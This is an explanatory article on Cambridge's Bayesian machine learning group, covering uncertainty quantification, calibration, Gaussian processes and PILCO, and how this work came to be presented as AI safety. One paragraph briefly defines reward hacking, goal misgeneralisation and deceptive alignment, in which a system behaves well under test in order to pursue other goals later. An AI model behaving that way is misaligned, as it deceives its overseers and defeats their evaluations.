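# Cambridge's probabilistic machine learning tradition and uncertainty as an approach to AI safety

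## What does it mean for a model to know what it does not know?

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that deals with how much to trust a prediction. Most models return only an answer, such as that a scan shows no tumour. A model with uncertainty estimates adds a number for how likely the answer is to be right, or a range in which the true value should fall. The Machine Learning Group in the University of Cambridge's engineering department became known for an approach that treats learning as a calculation with probabilities. From about 2016, some of the researchers who had trained there presented this work as AI safety, arguing that a system able to signal its own likely errors can warn a person or defer, which means passing the decision to a person or a safer fallback.

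A model "knows" what it does not know, in a statistical sense, if its answers are wrong more often when its stated confidence is low, and if that confidence matches how often it is right. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### Learning by Bayes' rule

The same data usually fit many models. Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, an overview written at Cambridge, therefore describes learning as a change in the probabilities of all the candidates. Each hypothesis θ (a possible bias of a coin, say, or one setting of all the weights in a neural network) starts with a prior probability P(θ). Once the data D are in, it has a posterior probability P(θ | D), which follows from Bayes' rule:

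P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the observed data likely. Dividing by P(D) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

To predict an outcome y for a new input x, the Bayesian does not pick the best hypothesis and discard the others. Every hypothesis makes its prediction, and the posterior supplies the weights for an average over all of them. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

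p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 90% of the time, with a prior probability of one half on each. It then lands heads three times in a row. That result has a probability of 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.729 if it is biased, so the posterior probability that it is biased rises to about 0.85. The predictive probability of another head is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. Assuming the coin is biased, the likelier hypothesis, would give 0.90. The two figures differ because the first accounts for uncertainty about which coin it is. A conventional neural network's predictions leave out the corresponding uncertainty about its weights, because training ends with a single setting of them.

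### Noise and ignorance

The next toss is uncertain because even a coin of known bias lands unpredictably, and because the bias itself is in doubt. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates these two sources with a standard identity, in which the variance of a prediction equals the average noise that the hypotheses predict plus the variance between their average predictions. Before any toss, the coin's total variance of 0.21 divides into 0.17 of noise and 0.04 of disagreement between hypotheses. After three heads, the disagreement has halved to 0.02. Statisticians call the noise aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for a dice player. The disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right.

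The best-known illustration comes from Yarin Gal, who earned his doctorate in the Cambridge group and used the example in an argument about safety. A website uses a classifier trained on photographs of dogs to identify their breed, and a user uploads a photograph of a cat. Because the classifier's output probabilities must add up to one across its list of dog breeds, it assigns all of the probability to dogs and may assign most of it to a single breed.

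A dog-breed classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds. Even if the training data contain thousands of examples of both, the picture lacks the detail needed to tell them apart. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and a better camera would help. The same classifier may be given a perfectly sharp photograph of a cat. It has no relevant training data, so many settings of the network's weights fit the dogs equally well and disagree about the cat. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training on labelled pictures of cats would help. If the user insists on a breed for the cat, the best response would be to give one with a warning that the picture lies far from anything in the training data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the growing interest in this distinction with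 practical applications and their safety requirements.

Researchers dispute how cleanly the two can be separated, partly because the division depends on the model. In an example from Haußmann and colleagues, the roll of a die is random for a model that records only the faces but determined for one that tracks the throw in full physical detail. (They exempt quantum events, which are random by physical law.) Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the whole discussion is incoherent because several distinct quantities go by each name. The coin illustrates another of their complaints, since the figure for its noise fell from 0.17 to 0.11 during the three tosses even though the coin itself did not change. With limited data, that figure only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after endless data, and the estimate can be poor.

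Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data can remove, but this definition also fits the cat example poorly. Another million photographs of dogs would barely reduce the model's uncertainty about the cat, while a few labelled cats would reduce it quickly. Young (2026) proves the general point with a similar construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit fixes the label, and the first region carries no information about that bit. Uncertainty about the second region therefore stays at one full bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation there removes it. The field's standard information-theoretic measure counts that whole bit as epistemic, which contradicts the definition. "Reducible" has a fixed meaning only once someone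 specifies which data are available.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also overlap in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimators designed to do so. It concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. The terms are still useful, but only as a rough guide to what would help.

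### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Bayes' rule keeps a set of probabilities consistent with one another but doesn't guarantee that they match how often events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the events they give a 30% probability happen in the long run. But this expectation is calculated from the Bayesian's own prior and hypotheses, which may be wrong, so an outsider has to check calibration by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

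Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, carry the definition over to classifiers. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. No finite test can establish this for every p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

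ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 are right. The model is overconfident, and because all the predictions fall in one bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. Now add another 100 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The ECE halves to 0.075, although the first 100 predictions are still just as overconfident. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also describe the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which is still 0.15. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In their tests, a 110-layer network classified images more accurately than an older five-layer one but was much worse calibrated.

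The second example is a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. The forecasts have an expected calibration error of zero, but they are useless for telling wet days from dry ones.

An older measure, the Brier score, takes both into account. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a perfect score is 0. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain how it divides into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. The refinement score is the variance in outcomes among cases with the same forecast, so it is low when those cases turn out alike. The table gives these scores for the two examples and for a third from Foster and Hart, in which rain falls on alternate days and the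 forecast is 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one.

| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90%, right 75% of the time | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.21 |
| Always 30%, event happens 30% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 75% before wet days, 25% before dry days | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The first two forecasters have the same Brier score, though only one has a calibration error. Neither distinguishes between cases, since each puts them all in a single bin. Their refinement scores differ only because the events they forecast have different base rates. As *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models succeed, points out, a forecaster who always states the base rate q scores q(1 − q). The third forecaster has the worst calibration error in the table but sorts the days perfectly.

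Calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are therefore different properties, and calibration is much easier to repair. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can replace each forecast with the frequency that followed it. This turns the third forecaster's 75% and 25% into 100% and 0%, which is perfect. The same repair turns the first model's 90% into 75%, but the model discriminates no better than before. Foster and Hart recall an earlier theorem that certain procedures can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of meteorology, and they conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. Brier, the meteorologist who devised the score, had warned long before, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how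 useful the forecasts are.

Researchers often measure separation on its own with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Applied to confidence, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when separation is perfect. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration.

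A calibrated forecast may not distinguish one case from another, which matters when somebody acts on it. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, considers a person who loses one unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and three by getting wet without one. With calibrated forecasts, the best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who relies on a constant 30% forecast therefore takes it every day, and over 100 days with 30 wet ones loses 70 units. They would have lost 90 by always leaving it at home, so the forecast helped, but a forecaster who could pick out the wet days would have reduced the loss to zero. The same limitation applies when a model defers cases to a person. A medical classifier that reports 75% confidence for every scan, and is right on 75% of them, describes its overall accuracy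 correctly but doesn't help anyone choose which scans a doctor should look at.

### When the test no longer resembles the use

A model's calibration error depends on the data used to measure it. If the constant forecaster is used in a town where it rains on 60% of days, its expected calibration error goes from zero to 0.30, even though its forecasts stay the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The cat on the dog website is an extreme case. Höltgen quantifies how reliable a good calibration record is when there is no shift. If a predictor's average calibration error over a whole population is 0.2, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 0.05. This bound applies only to cases from the same population. Haußmann and colleagues note that whether the reported uncertainty rises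 at all under a shift depends on the method.

A model can also go wrong because every hypothesis it considers is false, which is called model misspecification. Suppose the coin from earlier lands heads 70% of the time, and 100 tosses bring 70 heads, but the only hypotheses are still "50%" and "90%". This result is more than 1,200 times as likely under "50%" as under "90%", so the posterior settles almost completely on the fair coin. The epistemic variance drops nearly to zero, and the prediction for the next toss is 50%. More tosses would only add to the certainty. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) reports that some authors count this kind of error as epistemic uncertainty and others do not. Under either convention, the spread of the posterior does not reveal the error.

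These failures all concern predictions. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, has its own terms. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the system's designers did not want. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing, in new conditions, an unintended goal that happened to fit the training data. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves as intended during training or testing in order to pursue other goals later.

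## How did Cambridge become a centre of probabilistic machine learning?

The Machine Learning Group formed in 2006 and 2007, when Zoubin Ghahramani and Carl Rasmussen joined Cambridge's engineering department. By then, researchers in the university's physics department had been doing Bayesian work on neural networks for more than ten years. Much of what the group became known for started elsewhere, especially in Toronto and London.

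### MacKay in Cambridge, Neal in Toronto

David MacKay studied natural sciences at Cambridge and earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology with John Hopfield, a physicist who worked on neural networks. He returned to Cambridge in 1992 as a research fellow. The University of Cambridge's obituary, *Professor Sir David MacKay 1967–2016* (2016), lists Bayesian methods for neural networks among his fundamental contributions and records that he started and led the physics department's Inference Group.

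Neural networks gave answers without error bars, and their designers had no agreed way to choose a network's size. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) addressed both problems by assigning probabilities to the possible values of a network's weights. This produced error bars on the weights and the output, as well as a score for comparing whole models, which MacKay called the evidence. This score is P(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. It only rescales the posterior within one model, but it can be used to compare models because it measures how strongly each one predicted the data before it was fitted to them.

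Two models of a coin can be compared using ten tosses. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, it may have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. If five tosses land heads, the exact sequence has a probability of 1/1024 under the first model and 1/2772 under the second. The evidence favours the first model by 2.7 to 1, even though the second includes the fair coin as a possibility, because the second assigns more probability to lopsided sequences, which did not occur. If nine tosses land heads, the evidence favours the second model by about 9 to 1.

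MacKay described this penalty on needless flexibility as an automatic form of Occam's razor. He also found that networks with higher evidence tended to predict new data better, as long as the models suited the problem. That condition matters because a comparison among bad models can still produce a clear winner, as with the coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

Radford Neal worked on the same problem in Toronto, where he was a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Averaging exactly over every possible setting of a network's weights is infeasible, so MacKay approximated the posterior, while Neal drew samples from it with hybrid Monte Carlo. This technique, which comes from physics, explores the possible weights by treating them as the position of a particle with momentum. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, presented the result as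 a way to use such networks "safely" when data are limited. He meant safe from overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data and then predicts badly.

Neal (1994) had also shown that a network with Gaussian priors on its output weights becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. This suggested that researchers could leave out the network and work with the functions directly.

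### The turn to Gaussian processes

Rasmussen, another of Hinton's doctoral students, worked on Gaussian processes with Christopher Williams of Aston University in Birmingham. In their mid-1990s conference paper, *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, they pointed out that the Bayesian averaging that was so hard for neural networks becomes exact matrix arithmetic for a Gaussian process once a few settings are fixed. They did not claim that the basic method was new. Geostatisticians already used it, mostly for maps in two or three dimensions, and called it kriging.

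They tested it on MacKay's problem of predicting the position of a jointed robot arm from 200 noisy examples. The Gaussian process had a test error of 1.126, against 1.146 for MacKay's network and 1.094 for Neal's, where about 1.0 was the best any method could achieve. On five real data sets, Neal's approach came first, Gaussian processes second and MacKay's framework fourth out of five methods, though they had not yet checked whether the differences were statistically significant. These rankings measured accuracy and did not test whether the error bars were the right width, which is the property that later safety arguments depend on.

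The computing time grew with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times the data took a thousand times as long. Williams and Rasmussen thought a few hundred examples were feasible on the workstations of the time. A series of Cambridge doctoral students worked on reducing the computing time.

The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), followed a decade later. It gave a unified account of the theory and the algorithms, was free to read online, and won a prize from the International Society for Bayesian Analysis in 2009. People often associate the book with Cambridge, though neither author worked there when it appeared. The *Workshop Schedule* for a June 2006 meeting on Gaussian processes at Bletchley Park lists Rasmussen at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen and Williams at Edinburgh. Neil Lawrence, a leading figure in the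 subject who was then at Sheffield, opened the meeting, and MacKay gave the introductory tutorial.

### A group in the engineering department

Ghahramani took his doctorate with Michael Jordan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then worked with Hinton in Toronto. From 1998 to 2005 he was a founding member of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research centre at University College London. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Zoubin Ghahramani joins the Department* says his professorship began in January 2006. In it he praised Cambridge's strength in Bayesian statistics and machine learning, and said he hoped to help make the university a world leader in both.

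Rasmussen, whom Ghahramani had co-supervised as a postdoctoral researcher, joined as a lecturer in March 2007, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's news page. Both founders and Neal had worked with Hinton, so the Bayesian and deep learning traditions, which later looked like rivals, had some of the same teachers.

MacKay gave one of the two courses that taught students the approach. It covered information theory and neural networks, and he taught it to senior physics students for about ten years. He recalled in *Video Lectures on Information Theory, Pattern Recognition, and Neural Networks* (2012) that the course ended in 2009 because of his work as a government scientific adviser on energy, and that his research group helped him recreate it on video. His 2003 textbook was also free online. He returned to Cambridge in 2013 as Regius Professor of Engineering, in the same department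 as the Machine Learning Group, and died in 2016, aged 48.

Ghahramani started the second course, 4F13, in the autumn of 2006. The syllabus for early 2008, when he and Rasmussen taught the course together, ran from Bayes' rule through approximate inference to decision-making and listed MacKay's book as recommended reading. It had no lectures devoted to Gaussian processes, but by autumn 2025 the course had four lectures and the first piece of coursework on them. The computer science department now sends its students to that part of the course.

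The university, Microsoft Research and PASCAL, a European research network, ran the two-week *Machine Learning Summer School (MLSS), Cambridge 2009* (2009). The speakers included Ghahramani, Rasmussen, MacKay and Philip Dawid, whose theorem on calibration appeared above. Hinton lectured on deep networks, and Jordan gave a lecture titled "Bayesian or Frequentist, Which Are You?" The lectures reached many more people as videos. The most popular, an introduction to Bayesian inference by Christopher Bishop of Microsoft Research, has had about 370,000 views.

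Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge contributed to teaching as well as funding. Bishop wrote the other textbook that 4F13 recommended in 2008, and his colleague Tom Minka taught approximate inference at the summer school. The company also gave Ghahramani a research award in 2006 and funded one of the group's doctoral students.

### Learning as inference under uncertainty

Ghahramani made the general case for treating learning as inference in a 2015 review in *Nature*. The review then described progress in four areas, none of which is about safety: writing probabilistic models as computer programs, optimising functions that take substantial resources to evaluate, compressing data, and discovering models automatically.

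He explained his reasons more informally in a 2017 lecture at the University of Oxford. He argued that probability is as fundamental to uncertainty as calculus is to rates of change. Bayesians have to represent uncertainty about everything they have not measured. In a neural network, this includes the weights and also choices such as the number of layers, which engineers usually fix by hand.

Ghahramani used the example of a self-driving car to explain why the probabilistic approach mattered even when deep learning was succeeding without it. He wanted the car's stated probability that a pedestrian is in front of it to be calibrated, so that the car could act on the number. He could tolerate mistakes, but not very confident ones, because then nobody would know when to trust the system. He also argued that large data sets do not remove the problem of uncertainty, since a hospital may hold millions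 of records and still have only a few test results for any one patient.

Ghahramani said, however, that his main motivation was a wish to automate. He disliked how much human tweaking went into systems that were supposed to learn from data, and MacKay's evidence framework offered a way to let the computer choose between simple and complex models. Reliability was one benefit among several, and the researchers had built most of the tools for other purposes before the later arguments about safety.

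The lecture also leaves a problem unsolved. Researchers cannot compute the full average over hypotheses for a neural network of useful size, so they approximate it, and the argument for the exact average does not show that the approximation will be any good. Many of the group's students worked on this problem.

### The students and their subjects

The Cambridge Machine Learning Group lists more than 100 former members. One line of their research made Gaussian processes practical for larger data sets. It began at the Gatsby Unit in London, where Edward Snelson, working with Ghahramani, replaced the full data set with a small number of artificial points and adjusted their positions to lose as little information as possible. In 2015 Ghahramani, Alexander Matthews of Cambridge and James Hensman, then at Sheffield, published a related method for classification. Thang Bui wrote a thesis on efficient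 approximate inference for Gaussian processes. Mark van der Wilk and David Burt, two of Rasmussen's students, later studied how few artificial points are enough.

In a smaller line of work, Neil Houlsby and Ferenc Huszár worked with Ghahramani on active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people should label next. Active learning uses epistemic uncertainty directly, because a model learns little from a label for an example that is merely noisy.

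The third line returned to neural networks. In *Modern Deep Learning through Bayesian Eyes*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) began by observing that engineers relied on tricks they did not fully understand. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani argued that networks trained with dropout were already performing approximate Bayesian inference. If so, engineers could get uncertainty estimates from networks they already had. Yarin Gal took the idea to Oxford, where he set up his own group.

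Richard Turner, once a postdoctoral researcher with Ghahramani and now a professor in the group, supervised several of the theses in this area. Those he lists include Yingzhen Li's on approximate inference and six on neural processes, which are networks that learn from many small data sets how to make predictions with uncertainty from a handful of new observations. One of the six, Andrew Foong's, also covers approximate inference in Bayesian neural networks. Neural processes can be used in place of a Gaussian process and avoid much of its computation, and Turner's students have applied them to weather prediction.

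José Miguel Hernández-Lobato's career shows how methods moved between universities. He was a postdoctoral researcher with Ghahramani and then went to Harvard, where he and Ryan Adams, another former member of the Cambridge group, published a fast method for training Bayesian neural networks in 2015. Hernández-Lobato later returned to Cambridge and by 2020 was teaching 4F13 with Ghahramani.

Adrian Weller, who works on fairness and on making AI systems trustworthy, brought in questions about the people affected by predictions. He supervises students in a joint doctoral programme with the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, which began in 2014 according to Rasmussen and Schölkopf (2026, *Machine Learning*). David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who has since moved to Montreal, also supervised students there and taught 4F13 with Rasmussen in 2022–23. By then, some of Rasmussen's former students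 were moving into safety work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso joined FAR AI, a safety research organisation, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela became head of preparedness at OpenAI.

### The Bayesian Deep Learning workshops

From 2016, researchers with a renewed interest in Bayesian neural networks met regularly at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The announcement of the first workshop, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, traced the field to work by Neal, MacKay and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan in the 1990s. It attributed the field's later lapse to the older tools, which had not scaled to large data sets and had been forgotten. Ghahramani's keynote, *History of Bayesian neural networks* (2016), covered this past. Four of the six members of the closing panel (Mohamed, Blei and colleagues, *Panel Discussion*, 2016) had belonged to the Cambridge group: Shakir Mohamed, Adams, Hernández-Lobato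 and Gal.

Researchers outside Cambridge also developed these methods. The reading list for the 2017 workshop, on the NeurIPS site, includes two papers by Gal and Ghahramani and the one from Harvard. It also includes work by Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind on learning a distribution for each weight, and several papers by Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam and his co-authors. One of these, by Diederik Kingma, Tim Salimans and Welling, gave its own Bayesian interpretation of dropout in the same year as the Cambridge work.

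The organisers were similarly mixed. The 2019 team included Gal, Hernández-Lobato, Ghahramani and Eric Nalisnick, another former member of the Cambridge group, as well as Welling and Christos Louizos from Amsterdam and Kevin Murphy of Google. Li, Sebastian Farquhar from Gal's group in Oxford, and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a former student of Rasmussen's who was by then at New York University, joined for the 2021 workshop.

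In that year's announcement, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, Gal, Li and colleagues wrote that people must know when a model is making unsubstantiated guesses if they are to use deep learning responsibly. They also admitted that the field had an "evaluation crisis", because most papers tested their uncertainty estimates only on MNIST and CIFAR, two standard collections of small images. Good results on these don't show much about how well the estimates would work in a hospital or on a road, so after five years of workshops the organisers themselves thought the evidence was too weak for the uses they had in mind.

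### The group in 2026

The group is still large, with about 40 researchers in November 2025, according to Hernández Lobato's advertisement for doctoral students, *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge* (2025). Ghahramani remains a professor at Cambridge but is also a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where about one in six of the group's listed former members work or have worked. Neither he nor Rasmussen was among the three lecturers for 4F13 in autumn 2025. Cambridge's work on probabilistic methods is no longer centred on one corridor of the engineering building, since Lawrence and Huszár are now in the university's computer science department.

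A summer school on probabilistic machine learning drew 122 attendees and 21 speakers to the engineering department and Pembroke College in July 2026, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers. Turner leads Cambridge's part in a national research hub for probabilistic AI. He also works on weather forecasting, where forecasters have long given probabilities and can check them every day.

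The subjects have also broadened. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group still lists Gaussian processes and approximate inference among its research topics, along with fairness, interpretability and natural language processing. Its 2025 reading sessions, advertised on Talks.cam, included one on language models that generate text by diffusion, a method better known for producing images, and others on models that combine vision and language.

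## How does a Gaussian process produce its error bars?

A Gaussian process makes predictions based on how similar inputs are. The kernel, a function k(x, x′), defines this similarity by giving the covariance between the outputs at two inputs before any data arrive. If the covariance is high, the two outputs are probably close, and measuring one reveals a lot about the other. To model the temperature along a river, for example, someone has to decide how far downstream a reading at one bridge is still informative, and the kernel expresses that decision as a formula.

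A common choice for a single numerical input is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2)

The squared exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian or RBF kernel, equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.01 when they are three units apart. It is the running example in *Regression*, the chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook that sets out the method. Functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process with this kernel are smooth curves that take about one unit of distance to change much.

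### A prediction from one observation

Suppose each of n measurements equals the function's value plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The measurements and the unknown value at a new input x are then jointly Gaussian, and a standard formula gives the distribution of one part of a joint Gaussian once the rest is known. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction is a Gaussian with

mean = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

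variance = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here y is the list of measurements, K is the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs, kₓ lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus the amount the data explain.

With a single measurement, y = 1 at x = 0, and a noise variance of 0.01, the matrix K + σ²I is the number 1.01. The mean is k/1.01 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.01.

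| New input x | Kernel value k | Mean | Variance | Mean ± 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.99 to 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | −1.99 to 2.01 |

At x = 3 the prediction has almost returned to the prior, which is the prediction without any data. This variance is epistemic, and forecasting a new noisy measurement would add 0.01 of aleatoric variance. In his lecture at the University of Oxford, Ghahramani presented this widening of the error bars as the behaviour he wanted from neural networks outside the range of their training data.

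The error bars depend only on the kernel, the noise level and where the measurements lie, because the measured values do not appear in the formula for the variance. If the reading at x = 0 had been 100, the mean at x = 1 would be about 60 and the variance still 0.64, even though the prior made a reading of 100 all but impossible. A surprising result therefore widens the error bars only if it leads someone to change the kernel or the noise level.

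### Choosing the kernel's settings

The most important setting is usually the length-scale ℓ, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. It enters the kernel as exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), so the example above used ℓ = 1. With ℓ = 3, the same observation would give a variance of 0.64 at x = 3, instead of almost 1.

Users normally choose ℓ and the noise level by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the quantity that MacKay called the evidence. For a Gaussian process it has an exact formula:

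log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

Rasmussen's Cambridge course slides, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022), describe the log marginal likelihood as a data-fit term plus a complexity penalty. The penalty comes from the determinant |K + σ²I|, which is large when the model spreads its probability over many different data sets.

Two measurements one unit apart are enough to show the effect. If they are 1 and 0.9, with the same noise as before, the marginal likelihood is about 4 times higher for a length-scale of 3 than for one of 0.3. Most of that difference comes from the determinant, because the longer length-scale concentrates its probability on pairs of similar values. If the measurements are 1 and −1, the marginal likelihood is more than 700,000 times higher for the shorter length-scale.

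A wrong length-scale also distorts the split between noise and uncertainty about the function. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted models with the length-scale fixed at the wrong value. At 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, because the function could bend enough to follow every wiggle in the data. The fitted noise rose to 0.89 at a length-scale of 3, where the function was too smooth to follow the wiggles and they had to be counted as noise. In this case the marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings. It is less dependable in general, because it can overfit and is sensitive to prior assumptions, as *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) discusses.

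### The cubic cost and inducing points

The cubic growth in computing time comes from solving n equations in n unknowns. Eliminating one unknown means updating up to n² numbers, and there are n unknowns to eliminate. The textbook's algorithm takes about n³/6 operations, and the user has to rerun it for every length-scale they try.

This was a problem even in the textbook's own example, in which the model learns what torque a robot arm's joint needs for a given movement. There were 44,484 training cases, so Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation built on 4,096 of them. The approximation's squared error was 1.1% of the variance in the test data, compared with 7.5% for linear regression. It also gave the true torques higher probability than linear regression did, and that probability depends on the width of the error bars as well as on accuracy.

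Inducing points, the artificial points that Snelson and Ghahramani used, are a more flexible version of the same idea. The model summarises everything it has learned as the function's values at m of these points. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the computation required as roughly nm² + m³. With n = 100,000 data points and m = 500 inducing points, that is about 40,000 times less than n³.

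Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020) proved in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* that, for the squared exponential kernel and inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution in D dimensions, a number of inducing points m proportional to (log n)^D makes the approximation arbitrarily close to the exact posterior. If m had to grow in proportion to n, the amount of computation would still be cubic in n. For a million data points, (log n)^D is about 14 when D = 1 but far more than a million when D = 10, so the guarantee is mainly useful when the inputs have few dimensions.

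Larger computers and better algorithms have since made it possible to use Gaussian processes on larger data sets. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that, on about two million points, using 218,000 inducing points cut the computing time from 68 minutes to 17 and worsened the error measures by less than 10%. *gp2Scale* (2025) describes exact inference on 10 million points, using kernels that are exactly zero beyond some distance, so that most entries in the matrix are zero.

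### When the kernel does not suit the world

The error bars are right only if the kernel's assumptions are, and the squared exponential kernel makes a very strong one. It assumes a function so smooth that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, prove what follows from this. If n noise-free measurements lie anywhere in an interval of length w, the variance throughout the interval is at most

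2 × (√2 w / ℓ)²ⁿ / n!

The factorial eventually outgrows everything else in the bound. In the worked example, one measurement at x = 0 left the variance at x = 3 almost at its prior value. With sixty noise-free measurements between 0 and 1, the bound puts the variance at x = 3 below one millionth, even though every measurement is at least two units away. The variance also tends to zero as noisy measurements accumulate, but the theorem for that case gives no rate.

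The error bars are therefore not guaranteed to widen away from the data. With enough data in one place, this kernel gives near-certain predictions in places nobody has measured. Fitting the length-scale does not help, since a shorter one slows the fall in variance equally everywhere. Karvonen and Oates accept that the kernel often works, but they object to popular software using it by default. They recommend Matérn kernels, which assume rougher functions. With a Matérn kernel, the variance at a point can approach zero only if there are measurements arbitrarily close to it.

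Graziani and Ngom (2025) argue in *Kernel Model Validation* that a Gaussian process's uncertainty has little quantitative value until someone has established how well calibrated it is, and they propose a formal test of the kernel to do this. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, instead change the inference method to target the quality of the predictions. In their experiments, this gave better calibrated predictions than standard Gaussian processes when the model was misspecified.

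### PILCO: planning with an uncertain model

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), short for probabilistic inference for learning control, is the Cambridge tradition's clearest case of uncertainty improving action. It presents a method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to reduce a numerical penalty. Such methods often needed hundreds or thousands of trials even for simple tasks, enough to wear out a cheap robot. A learned model of how the robot moves can replace most of those trials with calculation, as long as the planner does not rely on it too heavily.

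When data are scarce, many different models fit the robot's recorded movements. If a planner picks one and assumes it is correct, the model's predictions about places the robot has never been are arbitrary, with nothing to mark them as such. Searching for the best plan makes this worse, since the search tends to select plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

PILCO starts by applying random controls and recording what happens. It then learns the dynamics with a separate Gaussian process for each component of the state, such as the cart's velocity or the pole's angle. Each Gaussian process takes the current state and control as input and predicts the change in its component over one time step. PILCO sets the length-scales by maximizing the marginal likelihood.

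PILCO evaluates a controller by predicting the sequence of states that would follow from using it. After one step the state is uncertain, so the input to the next prediction is a distribution instead of a single point. The variance of the next change is then the average of the Gaussian process's variance over the possible inputs plus the variance of its mean across them. In the one-observation example, if the input were equally likely to be 0 or 1, these two terms would be 0.32 and 0.04, giving 0.36 in total. The exact distribution after such a step is no longer Gaussian, so PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, a technique called moment matching, and repeats the calculation to the end of the plan.

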